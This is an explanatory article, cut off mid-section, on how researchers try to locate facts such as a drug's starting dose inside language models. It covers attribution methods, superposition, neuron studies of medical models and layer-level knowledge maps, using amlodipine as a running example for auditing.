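# Knowledge localisation and auditing of medical language models

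## What would it mean for a model to store a drug dose in one place?

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a language model produce a given fact. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that its developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chat assistants and many newer tools for doctors and patients run on such models. Facts end up in the numbers, called weights or parameters, as a by-product of training rather than being entered by hand. People who want to check or correct a fact would like to know where in the weights it is stored.

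Researchers have mostly studied where models store facts using examples such as capital cities and athletes. The stakes are higher in medicine because a wrong dose can injure someone. An auditor, meaning anyone whose job is to judge whether a medical model is fit for use, might hope to find the dose inside the model and inspect it there. Whether this makes sense depends on how these models work and on what "find" means. For example, an auditor might look for where a model stores the answer to "What is the usual starting dose of amlodipine for an adult with high blood pressure?" Amlodipine is a common blood-pressure tablet, and the standard answer is 5 mg once a day.

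### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "What" is probably one token, while the rarer word "amlodipine" is probably several, though the split varies between models. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each vector has 12,288 numbers (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *How might LLMs store facts*).

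The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It can combine information from the earlier fragments of "amlodipine" at the last fragment, so that one vector represents the whole drug name, and it can bring together the drug, "starting" and "adult" at the end of the question. The second part, the feed-forward block (often called an MLP), then transforms each token's vector separately.

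Both parts add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Halfway through the layers, the stream at the end of the question might carry traces of the drug's name, its class, a prediction that a number comes next, and some tendency towards 5.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

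$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an invented example, a model gives the token "5" a logit of 7 and the token "10" a logit of 5. The difference of 2 makes "5" about 7.4 times as probable as "10", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

The model then emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Writing "5 mg once daily" therefore takes at least four runs: one for the number, one for the unit and at least two for the frequency. A dose of 2.5 mg can take more, because many models split the number into "2", "." and "5", and the "2" could equally begin "2 mg". Some models also write a dozen words of preamble before any number. The answer is therefore spread over several predictions, regardless of how the model computes each one.

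### Feed-forward blocks as memories

People who look for where a language model stores facts tend to look in the feed-forward blocks, partly because these hold most of the model's parameters. By Sanderson and Sun's count, each of GPT-3's 96 blocks has about 1.2 billion parameters, and together they hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion. There is also experimental evidence. Sanderson and Sun report that researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a model matches athletes to their sports and concluded in December 2023 that facts seem to be stored in these blocks, though they could not fully explain the mechanism.

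A block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to that list, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the original length. In the simplest case, the function sets every negative number to zero. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, and it has a single activation value for each token. GPT-3 has just under 50,000 neurons per block. Llama-2-7B, a smaller open model from Meta, has 11,008 in each of its 32 layers (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025, *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*), or about 352,000 in all.

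Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read this arithmetic. With the bias terms left out, the block computes

$$FF(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $f$ is the function in the middle. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ from the first matrix and a value $v_i$ from the second. The activation $m_i$ measures how well the input matches the key, and the block adds the value to the stream, scaled by $m_i$. The block is called a "memory" because it matches patterns and adds the content associated with them.

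Sanderson and Sun build a toy example around the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the same construction works for a drug. Suppose one direction in the vector space stands for "amlodipine", a nearly perpendicular one stands for "starting dose", and a neuron's key is the sum of the two. An input that contains both ideas then scores 2 against the key, and an input with only one of them scores at most 1. After subtracting 1 and setting negatives to zero, the neuron is active only when both are present. If its value points in the direction of "5 mg", the block adds "5 mg" to the stream exactly when someone asks about the starting dose of amlodipine, so the dose would be stored in one place. Sanderson and Sun add that individual neurons in real models very rarely represent anything so clean.

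Experiments by Geva and colleagues provide similar evidence. They used a small, non-medical model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to match topics, such as television shows.

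The values followed a less clear pattern. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that each value most strongly promotes is the one that came next in its key's best example. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the rate reached 3.5 per cent, which is thousands of times better than chance, but the great majority of neurons still failed this strict test. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least about 68 per cent of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Where a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a word like "the" or "of". On this evidence, the "5" in an answer about amlodipine is more likely to be produced jointly by many neurons, and then adjusted by later layers, than retrieved from a single entry.

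Newer models use a variant in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The key-value reading seems to hold for these models too. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested it on general text in models that include Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the models' own neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features meant to be easier to interpret. The neurons were about as interpretable as those features, on automatic measures and in human inspection.

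### Why one neuron can serve many facts

A feature is any property of the input that the model tracks, such as "this is a drug name" or "this text is French". Part of the untidiness arises because a model can have more features than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, in this case, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

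Superposition is the leading explanation of how a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Sanderson and Sun pass on a viewer's estimate that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions could hold over 40 billion directions at least 85 degrees apart. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere, and each active feature looks a little like weak activity in others. When features are rare, two are seldom active at once, so there is little interference.

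Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in tiny networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but stored more than two, with interference between them, when the features were rare. The researchers say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

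Amlodipine is rare in general text and seldom appears in passages about unrelated topics such as date formats, so a model could plausibly store its dose in neurons that it also uses for those topics. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions, but the ordinary next-token training loss has no term that marks a dose as safety-critical. A neuron that is active on "amlodipine" therefore may not be specific to amlodipine, and the dose may correspond to a particular combination of many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things.

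### What there is to know about one dose

So far "the dose" has meant the number 5. The official US label for the generic tablet, Greenstone's *AMLODIPINE BESYLATE* (revised in December 2020), includes much more than that number, and a model can get each part wrong independently.

| Part of the knowledge | On the label | An error in this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and class | A calcium channel blocker | Treats it as a beta blocker, still answers 5 mg |
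| Number | 5, as the usual adult start for high blood pressure | Starts at 10 mg |
| Unit | Milligrams; tablets of 2.5, 5 and 10 mg | 5 micrograms |
| Frequency | Once daily | 5 mg twice daily, which doubles the dose |
| Safe range | Maximum 10 mg once daily; in general 7 to 14 days between increases | Raises the dose to 20 mg |
| Exceptions | 2.5 mg is an option for small, fragile or elderly patients, for those with liver disease, and alongside other blood-pressure drugs; 2.5 to 5 mg at ages 6 to 17 | Gives every patient the standard adult answer |

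For amlodipine, 5 mg is the usual adult starting dose, the top of the children's range, the bottom of the 5 to 10 mg range for angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart), and a tablet strength. A neuron that made "5" more likely whenever amlodipine appeared would help with all of these answers but would not distinguish a starting dose from a maximum. The label also gives 20 mg as the daily limit for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in patients taking amlodipine. A model could therefore have a strong and accurate association between "amlodipine" and "20 mg", but 20 mg would be a dangerous answer to a question about amlodipine's own dose.

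A simple rule that ill patients get less would not cover the exceptions. According to an older label on the website of the FDA, the US drug regulator, kidney failure hardly affects how the body handles amlodipine, and patients with it may receive the usual starting dose. Elderly patients and those with liver disease clear the drug more slowly, which raises their exposure by roughly 40 to 60 per cent. A model that relied only on a rule of thumb about failing organs would therefore be right about liver disease but wrong about kidney failure. According to the label, frail patients *may* start on 2.5 mg, so the best answer for them is a hedged one rather than a single number.

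The question "Where is the dose?" is badly posed unless the person asking specifies which part they mean, because the class, the number and the liver exception could each involve different neurons in different layers.

### Three meanings of "stored here"

The word "stored" also needs clarifying. According to an August 2026 survey of the field, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, much of the disagreement over whether models localise knowledge comes from treating three different claims as one.

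Representational localisation means that the fact can be read from a small set of the model's internal units. Suppose a researcher runs a model on questions about several hundred drugs, records the activations of twenty neurons, and trains a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict each drug's usual starting dose from those twenty values. The researcher has to leave amlodipine out of the training data, because otherwise the probe could learn to recognise the drug and supply the dose itself. If the probe then predicts 5 mg for amlodipine, does well on other drugs left out of training, and does much worse when it uses twenty different neurons, the dose can be read from the original twenty.

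Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes how the model expresses the fact. The researcher sets the same twenty activations to zero and asks the question again. If the probability of "5" falls sharply for amlodipine, while the answers about other drugs stay the same and the model still writes normally, those neurons affect this answer.

Editable localisation means that changing the weights of a small region changes the fact and little else. If a regulator lowered the recommended starting dose to 2.5 mg, an engineer could update the model by altering the weights of one feed-forward block. The model would then give 2.5 mg in response to any ordinary wording of the question, still give 10 mg as the maximum, and answer as before about every other drug.

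These are three different things, so success at one of them does not necessarily locate the dose. A probe may be able to read the dose from those neurons even if the model does not use them to produce its answer. Probes can also do well for reasons unrelated to what the model has learnt. Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognise general properties of a text from feed-forward activations in Llama-3.1-8B, and these scored 0.876. The same procedure scored 0.837 on a version with random weights, which had learnt nothing.

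Interventions can also mislead. Cutting the attention step that carries the drug's name to the end of the question would ruin the answer, even though that step contains no dose. Silencing a neuron that promotes digits in general might do the same. Conversely, a researcher might zero neurons that do contribute and find that the answer doesn't change, because a second pathway supplies the same number. A successful edit shows that a region can *control* the answer, but not that the old dose was ever there, because the new weights may outweigh an association that remains intact elsewhere. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments in which editing worked at locations other than the one that causal tracing, a standard intervention method, had identified.

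All three claims also depend on what counts as small. Locating a fact in 20 of Llama-2-7B's 352,000 neurons is a precise claim. Locating it in one layer may sound as precise, but a layer of that model has 11,008 neurons, and the feed-forward block of one GPT-3 layer has 1.2 billion parameters. The survey recommends that researchers state the size of the region along with the kind of localisation. They should also state which questions they used to test for the fact, since a site that matters for one wording may not matter for another.

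### Why an auditor would look inside

The simplest audit is to ask the model the question and compare its answer with the drug's label, and any auditor should do this first. But one correct answer covers only a small part of what users may ask. Another user may call the drug by its brand name, "Norvasc", or ask what to give her 84-year-old father, who has cirrhosis, without using the word "dose". Testing every combination of two drug names, six kinds of patient and ten phrasings takes 120 prompts for one tablet, and users will still ask in ways the auditor did not test.

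Models may have particular trouble with unusual patients. Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe how models tend to fall back on "textbook" responses, which raises doubts about their adequacy for atypical cases. Their evidence is fairly thin (they took their list of topics from a language model, GPT-o1, and then searched for studies to illustrate it), and they offer the results as hypotheses. But one would expect this failure if the training text contains "amlodipine 5 mg" thousands of times and the liver exception far less often. A test that uses only the standard question would miss it.

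Asking the model to explain its answer does not close the gap. As Fuellen and colleagues note, the procedure a model reports can differ substantially from the computation it performs. Its explanation might mention the patient's liver when the liver had no influence on the number. Looking inside the model could help because the same weights produce the answer to every wording, including the ones nobody thought to test. An auditor who could establish which parts of the model supply the 5, and whether "cirrhosis" in the prompt affects them, would have grounds to predict what the model will tell the woman with the 84-year-old father before she asks.

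## How are the neurons behind an answer found?

To find which neurons supply the 5 in "5 mg", an auditor could switch off each neuron in turn and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. In Llama-2-7B, that would take about 352,000 runs of the model for one wording of one question. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank the neurons similarly with far less computation. Their methods differ in what they treat as "the answer" and in which neurons they discard afterwards, and both choices affect what an auditor would find.

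### Turning a neuron up from zero

Much of this work starts from knowledge attribution, a method that Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They used BERT, an older and much smaller Google model that fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and recorded the probability of the correct word, "Dublin".

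Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when the researcher fixes one neuron's activation at $w$ and leaves the rest of the model alone. Let $\bar w$ be the activation that this neuron has in an ordinary run. The gradient $\partial P/\partial w$ is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. Knowledge attribution scales the neuron from zero up to $\bar w$, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies by $\bar w$:

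$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps. Dai and colleagues used 20.

$$\text{Attr}(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the researcher measures the gradient at four activations, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. If the gradients are 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, they sum to 0.20, and multiplying by 2.0/4 gives a score of 0.10. Raising the activation from zero to 2.0 therefore adds roughly 10 percentage points to the probability of the correct word.

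The gradient at 2.0 alone would have given 0.04 × 2.0 = 0.08, which is a little low. The error can be much larger when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1. The probability cannot rise much further, so the gradient at the neuron's actual value may be close to zero even if the neuron accounts for most of that probability. Adding up the gradients from zero to the actual value avoids this problem.

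When only one neuron is scaled, the integral is exactly $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the same result as switching the neuron off. Gradients are used for speed, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Scaling BERT's 36,864 neurons separately would have taken more than six million runs, so their program must have scaled many neurons together. In that case, the score only approximates the effect of removing one neuron, and the credit for an effect is split between two neurons that do the same job.

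A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the grammar of the sentence. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of nearly nine wordings for each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the top score, then retained only those that most of the wordings shared. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the proportion of wordings that had to share a neuron, for each type of fact, until the average fell between two and five.

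Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Dai and colleagues also tried choosing neurons only for their strong activation. Zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent, so strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons affect the answer. The facts tested were all general ones, such as capitals and birthplaces. Critics dispute whether neurons found this way hold the fact or merely influence the answer.

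### Why newer models needed a different procedure

Chen and colleagues adapt the method to Llama-2-7B and describe the original as limited to BERT-like models. Dai and colleagues had claimed that the original would generalise easily. This is true in principle, because the formula needs only a probability and an activation, but it is less obvious which ones to use in a model such as Llama.

BERT's blank holds one word, so there is one probability to track. A chat model might answer the amlodipine question with "5 mg once daily", "one 5 mg tablet each morning" or a paragraph of advice. The probability of the token "5" at one position covers only part of one answer, and the probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as the dose.

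The activation is less clear because Llama, unlike BERT, has gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

$$FFN(X) = \left(XW^U \odot \text{SiLU}(XW^G)\right) W^D$$

Here $X$ holds the incoming vectors, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that flattens negative inputs towards zero. A neuron's activation is $f \times g$, where $f$ is the number from the first matrix and $g$ is the number from the gate. The third matrix, $W^D$, turns this activation into a contribution to the residual stream.

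Chen and colleagues scale $f$ and take gradients with respect to it, because this found better neurons in their tests than using $g$. In theory the choice should make no difference, since halving either factor halves the product. The difference they saw probably comes from an implementation detail.

### From a question to a dozen neurons

The procedure is called Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA). It first rewrites the question as multiple choice, with three wrong options drawn at random from the answers to other questions in the same field. The prompt instructs the model to reply with only the letter. The long answer is then part of the prompt, so QRNCA only has to explain the probability of one token, the correct letter.

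A single prompt would pick up neurons that respond to its wording or to the letter of the correct option. Chen and colleagues therefore used three templates for each question and shuffled the order of the options. If each template uses only one order, at least one of the four letters is never the correct answer to that question.

They then ran the attribution on each prompt, with 16 steps, and added the scores:

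$$\text{na}(n) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{j=1}^{|Q|} \frac{\bar f_j}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_{q_j}\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar f_j\right)}{\partial f}$$

In this formula, $Q$ is the set of prompts for the question, $\bar f_j$ is the neuron's ordinary value of $f$ on prompt $q_j$, and $Z$ is the sum of the unnormalised scores of all neurons. Dividing by $Z$ puts the scores for different questions on the same scale. Otherwise, a question the model answers confidently could produce larger scores throughout than one where it is unsure.

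Neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score form the question's cluster. Many of these turn up for question after question, whatever the subject, and QRNCA reduces their weight with a term called inverse cluster attribution:

$$\text{ica}(n) = \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : n \in c\}| + 1}$$

The numerator is the number of clusters, one per question, and the denominator is the number of clusters that contain the neuron, plus one. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), a paper about human values in language models, compares this step to TF-IDF, a search-engine weighting that discounts words found in many documents.

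With 100 questions and natural logarithms, a neuron in one cluster gets a weight of ln(100/2) = 3.91, and a neuron in 20 clusters gets ln(100/21) = 1.56. The second neuron therefore needs an attribution score about 2.5 times as high to reach the same rank. Using another base would multiply every weight by the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

A neuron in 40 clusters would still get 0.89, but Chen and colleagues remove it with a separate rule, which discards as "common" any neuron that appears in more than 30 per cent of clusters. They looked at which tokens some of these common neurons promote and found, among others, one for the names of months, one for punctuation, one for "B" and one for "C". They report that some neurons for option letters in the top layers survived the filter.

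The final score is the attribution multiplied by the inverse cluster weight. Chen and colleagues took the 20 neurons with the highest scores and removed any common ones. They report that 12 to 17 remained on average for each subject or language, though their breakdown gives 11.1 for mathematics. As with the four neurons per fact in BERT, the settings largely determine this number, because the procedure keeps at most 20 neurons even if the model used 1,500.

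Chen and colleagues used 50 biology questions to choose the method's settings. Finding the neurons for one question took about 120 seconds on three V100 graphics processors from 2017, so an auditor with 1,000 drug questions would need about 33 hours on the same equipment. Their questions covered six high-school subjects and general facts in six languages. Changing the neurons generally affected the questions they were found for more than unrelated ones.

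### What this would look like for amlodipine

Nobody had applied QRNCA to clinical questions at that stage, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an auditor collects 100 questions about the usual starting doses of common drugs. For the amlodipine question, the auditor provides the correct option, "5 mg once a day", and three wrong ones from the rest of the list, such as "500 mg twice a day".

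Other tablets also start at 5 mg once a day, so random options could include the correct answer twice, and the auditor has to check for this. Random options can also be too easy, because a model could rule out 500 mg as an implausible dose for a blood-pressure tablet without knowing the dose of amlodipine. Options of 2.5 mg and 10 mg would be a stricter test, but QRNCA as published would include them only by chance.

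The auditor then writes three prompts with the options in different orders, runs the attribution on the correct letter in each, and does the same for the other 99 questions. Three of the neurons in the amlodipine cluster might come out like this:

| Invented neuron | Attribution | Clusters out of 100 | Weight | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on "amlodipine" | 0.04 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.156 | Kept |
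| Active on blood-pressure drugs | 0.06 | 20 | 1.56 | 0.094 | Kept if among the top 20 |
| Promotes the letter B | 0.20 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.178 | Removed as common |

The neuron for the letter B has by far the highest attribution. It would still rank first after weighting, and only the 30 per cent rule removes it.

The result also depends on the other 99 questions. If they were all about blood-pressure drugs, the second neuron would probably appear in most clusters and the rule would remove it too. If they were about geography and physics, the same neuron would appear in one cluster and look specific to amlodipine. The first neuron may also be less specific than it looks, because it might respond to any question about amlodipine, including questions about its class or maximum dose. To separate the starting dose from everything else the model associates with the drug, the auditor would have to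 include those questions in the comparison set.

### A cheaper score, and two roles for neurons

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) presents a method that needs only an ordinary run of the model, without gradients. The method relies on being able to apply the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the residual stream at any layer. This gives a provisional prediction that skips the remaining layers.

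To score a neuron in a feed-forward block, they compare this provisional prediction with and without the neuron's contribution:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

Here $w$ is the answer token, $h$ is the residual stream just before the block adds its output, and $v$ is the neuron's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its value vector.

The logarithm matters because the answer's probability is usually tiny until late in the model. For example, a middle-layer neuron that raises the probability of "5" from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the answer ten times as likely and scores 2.30, while a late neuron that raises it from 0.40 to 0.50 scores 0.22. Plain differences in probability would rank the late neuron first, with 0.10 against 0.009. When Yu and Ananiadou tried plain differences on Llama-7B, the top neurons all came from layers 23 to 31. The logarithmic score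 also picked out neurons from layer 17 onwards.

They tested the method on general trivia with six kinds of one-token answer: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They used only sentences for which the model already ranked the right token in its top ten. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring neurons for each sentence lowered the average probability of the right token from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B, and from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT2-large. Choosing the neurons by any of seven other single-run scores did not lower the probability as much. As in BERT, the size of a neuron's activation was a poor indicator of its importance. Zeroing the ten most active neurons in Llama-7B slightly raised the probability, to 22.9 per cent.

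Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their score with gradient methods, and Chen and colleagues did not include it among their baselines. The score clearly takes less compute, but it is not known whether it finds better or worse neurons than QRNCA. It works on one token at a time, so an answer such as "2.5 mg" would need a separate ranking for each token.

Another limit of the score is that it measures only how much a neuron directly promotes the answer, while some neurons contribute indirectly. Yu and Ananiadou therefore distinguish value neurons from query neurons. They would call the toy neuron whose key combines "amlodipine" and "starting dose" and whose value is "5 mg" a value neuron, because it promotes the answer itself. An earlier neuron that writes "amlodipine" into the residual stream would be a query neuron, because it promotes no number but the value neuron would stay inactive without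 it.

Another simple calculation finds the query neurons. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so its product with a value neuron's key splits into one term per contribution. The neurons with the largest terms did the most to activate the value neuron. Yu and Ananiadou wrote the calculation for an ungated block with one key per neuron. In Llama's gated blocks, each neuron effectively has two keys, one for $f$ and one for $g$, so the split is less exact.

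Yu and Ananiadou zeroed 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers for each sentence, and the probability of the correct token fell by about 95 per cent in both models. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1 per cent. Most value neurons promoted tokens related to the answer, but few query neurons had a meaning the researchers could recognise.

Many questions have "5" in the answer, so for the amlodipine question one would expect query neurons to hold much of the drug-specific information. QRNCA can find both query and value neurons, because its gradients run through all the later layers, but its single score does not distinguish between them. An auditor who looked only at value neurons might find neurons that produce numbers and miss the part of the computation that depends on amlodipine.

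A count by Yu and Ananiadou supports this concern. In Llama-7B, 84 value neurons ranked among the top 300 for more than half of the questions with numerical answers, compared with only 13 for questions about languages. The numerical questions were trivia, but a dose is also a number, so many of the neurons that score highly for a dose may be ones the model uses for numbers in general.

### Neuron studies of medical models

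Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found three neuron-level studies of medical question answering, and none covers drug doses. Medical journals may have published others.

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied six medical models and the four general models they were based on. Each neuron has a value vector, which holds thousands of positive and negative numbers. They changed the size of every number in the vector to the average size, keeping its sign. This preserves the neuron's overall strength but removes the differences in size between its numbers. They then measured how much the change reduced the logit difference between the correct option and the strongest wrong one.

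AFM-4.5B, one of the general models, has 663,552 such vectors, so Shreyas and colleagues first used a gradient estimate to narrow them to 256 per layer. They then tested these directly on MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, which left between 38 and 66 neurons in each medical model. They conservatively estimate that up to about a quarter of these could have been selected by chance.

Replacing the activations of these neurons with their average values lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6 to 28 points. The biggest drop was in AlphaMed-8B, from 71.3 to 42.9 per cent. That model's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, stayed at 85.0 per cent, so the neurons seem to matter for something narrower than medical knowledge as a whole. Shreyas and colleagues did not repeat the replacement with random neurons, which makes the size of the drops harder to judge.

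Their method would also be poor at finding the neurons behind a dose. It averages each neuron's effect over hundreds of exam questions, so it favours neurons that help with many of them. QRNCA discards such neurons. A neuron that mattered only for amlodipine would have almost no effect on the average and would probably not be selected.

In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) use "neuron" differently, to mean a single dimension of the vectors that pass between layers. They zeroed the dimensions that changed most when a prompt told Qwen2.5 models to answer in a particular clinical role, such as medical student. Zeroing one role's dimensions harmed answers given in other roles about as much as answers given in that role, so they found no separate mechanism for each role. The study examines the effect of the prompt and does not try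 to locate medical facts.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons linked to wrong answers in three medical models and in Llama-3.1-8B. One of their measures, which suits gated blocks well, is a neuron's contribution relative to its layer. They calculated it by multiplying the size of the neuron's activation by the length of its value vector, then dividing by the length of the block's whole output. They then trained probes to predict from the neurons of one layer whether the model's answer to an exam question would be wrong. The best probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

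Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons tracked a model's errors better than random ones only in small sets, mostly below about 50. The advantage was gone by 300 neurons, and in BioMistral-7B a random set of 500 scored 0.807, against 0.808 for the best probe. Steering the model through the selected neurons did not reliably change whether it answered correctly, and the effect was not clearly larger than with random neurons. Error in general may well be spread across more neurons than a single fact about a single drug. But an auditor with a list of 15 "amlodipine neurons" would still need to compare it with many random sets of 15 from the same layers before drawing conclusions from it.

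## How are layers and regions of a model mapped?

Ranking neurons gives a list of a dozen or so for one question, but some decisions need less detail. An engineer who wants to retrain part of a model on corrected drug information mainly has to choose which layers to retrain. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, presents charts called knowledge maps that are meant to help with that choice. The maps cover patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and drug doses in five open models, including Llama3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B.

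Each map combines four measures, and each measure produces a profile, meaning one number for every layer.

### Clusters of activations

The first measure tests whether a layer groups similar things together. For drugs, Marinescu and colleagues ran each model on short sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin", with different drugs substituted in, and recorded the activations at every layer. They labelled the drugs by mechanism of action and, separately, by medical specialty. If a layer represents mechanism, the vector for amlodipine should be closer to those of other calcium channel blockers than to those of beta blockers.

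The vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the researchers first compressed them to 30 with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then calculated a silhouette score for each point $i$:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from the point to the rest of its own group, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. If amlodipine lies 2 units from the other calcium channel blockers and 5 units from the beta blockers, it scores 3/5 = 0.6. If the distances are swapped, it scores −0.6. The layer's score is the average over all prompts, and a value near zero means the groups overlap.

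Most of the scores were low. For symptoms, the highest score for any layer across the five models was 0.24, in Qwen-32B, and the best layer of Gemma3-27B scored −0.10.

A high silhouette score shows that the labelled groups are separable at that layer, which is evidence of representational localisation. However, word fragments shared between drug names could also pull their vectors together and raise the score, even if the model encoded no pharmacology. Amlodipine, felodipine and nifedipine are all calcium channel blockers and all end in "-dipine", while the names of most beta blockers end in "-olol". Testing invented drug names with the same endings would be a useful check. UMAP could also affect the score, because the silhouette formula uses distances, which UMAP preserves less well than neighbourhoods.

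Ages don't fall into natural groups, so Marinescu and colleagues measured how close the points come to forming a line. For each age, they took the 20 nearest points and calculated $1 - \lambda_2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the spread in the widest direction and $\lambda_2$ the spread in the next widest. They found no clear measure of this kind for doses, so they left clustering out of the dosage maps.

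### Gradients of the weights

The second measure, saliency, is the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights:

$$\frac{\partial \log \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the expected answer, and $w$ is one weight. Marinescu and colleagues averaged the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $w$ over all the attention and feed-forward weights in a layer, and then over several prompts. Presumably they ignored the sign, since positive and negative gradients would otherwise cancel. Unlike knowledge attribution, saliency takes gradients with respect to weights instead of activations, and only at the weights' current values.

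In a layer with high saliency, a small change to the weights would change the answer a lot. Saliency could help someone choose which layers to retrain, but it is weak evidence about where the fact is stored. Some of the prompts begin "Answer with a single word only", and weights that help the model follow this instruction would also have large gradients. Gradient size also depends on the layer's numerical scale, which can vary for reasons unrelated to medicine.

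Saliency was highest in the last layers of Gemma3 and MedGemma, in the first layer of Qwen, and in layers 15 to 22 of GPT-OSS-120B. These differences give some reason for concern, because one would expect them if saliency mainly reflected the models' design.

### Removing a layer

The third measure is lesioning, a term from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities a patient loses when it is damaged. Marinescu and colleagues replaced one layer at a time with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so the residual stream passed through without that layer's contribution. They then asked the altered model a question, such as what side effects the diabetes drug metformin has. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the answer with the original and scored the degradation from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish).

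A high score shows that the answer depended on the layer, but the layer may be one that any fluent answer needs. If removing it turns the metformin answer into gibberish, the model would probably fail to name the capital of France as well. Removing a layer that stored only drug facts should leave the model writing good English but listing the wrong side effects. GPT-4o might give that answer a 4 or a 5, so a layer that mattered only for drugs could score lower than one that mattered for grammar.

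A low score is also hard to interpret, because later layers can partly compensate for a missing one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which backup components replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a layer that normally added 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

### Patching one run into another

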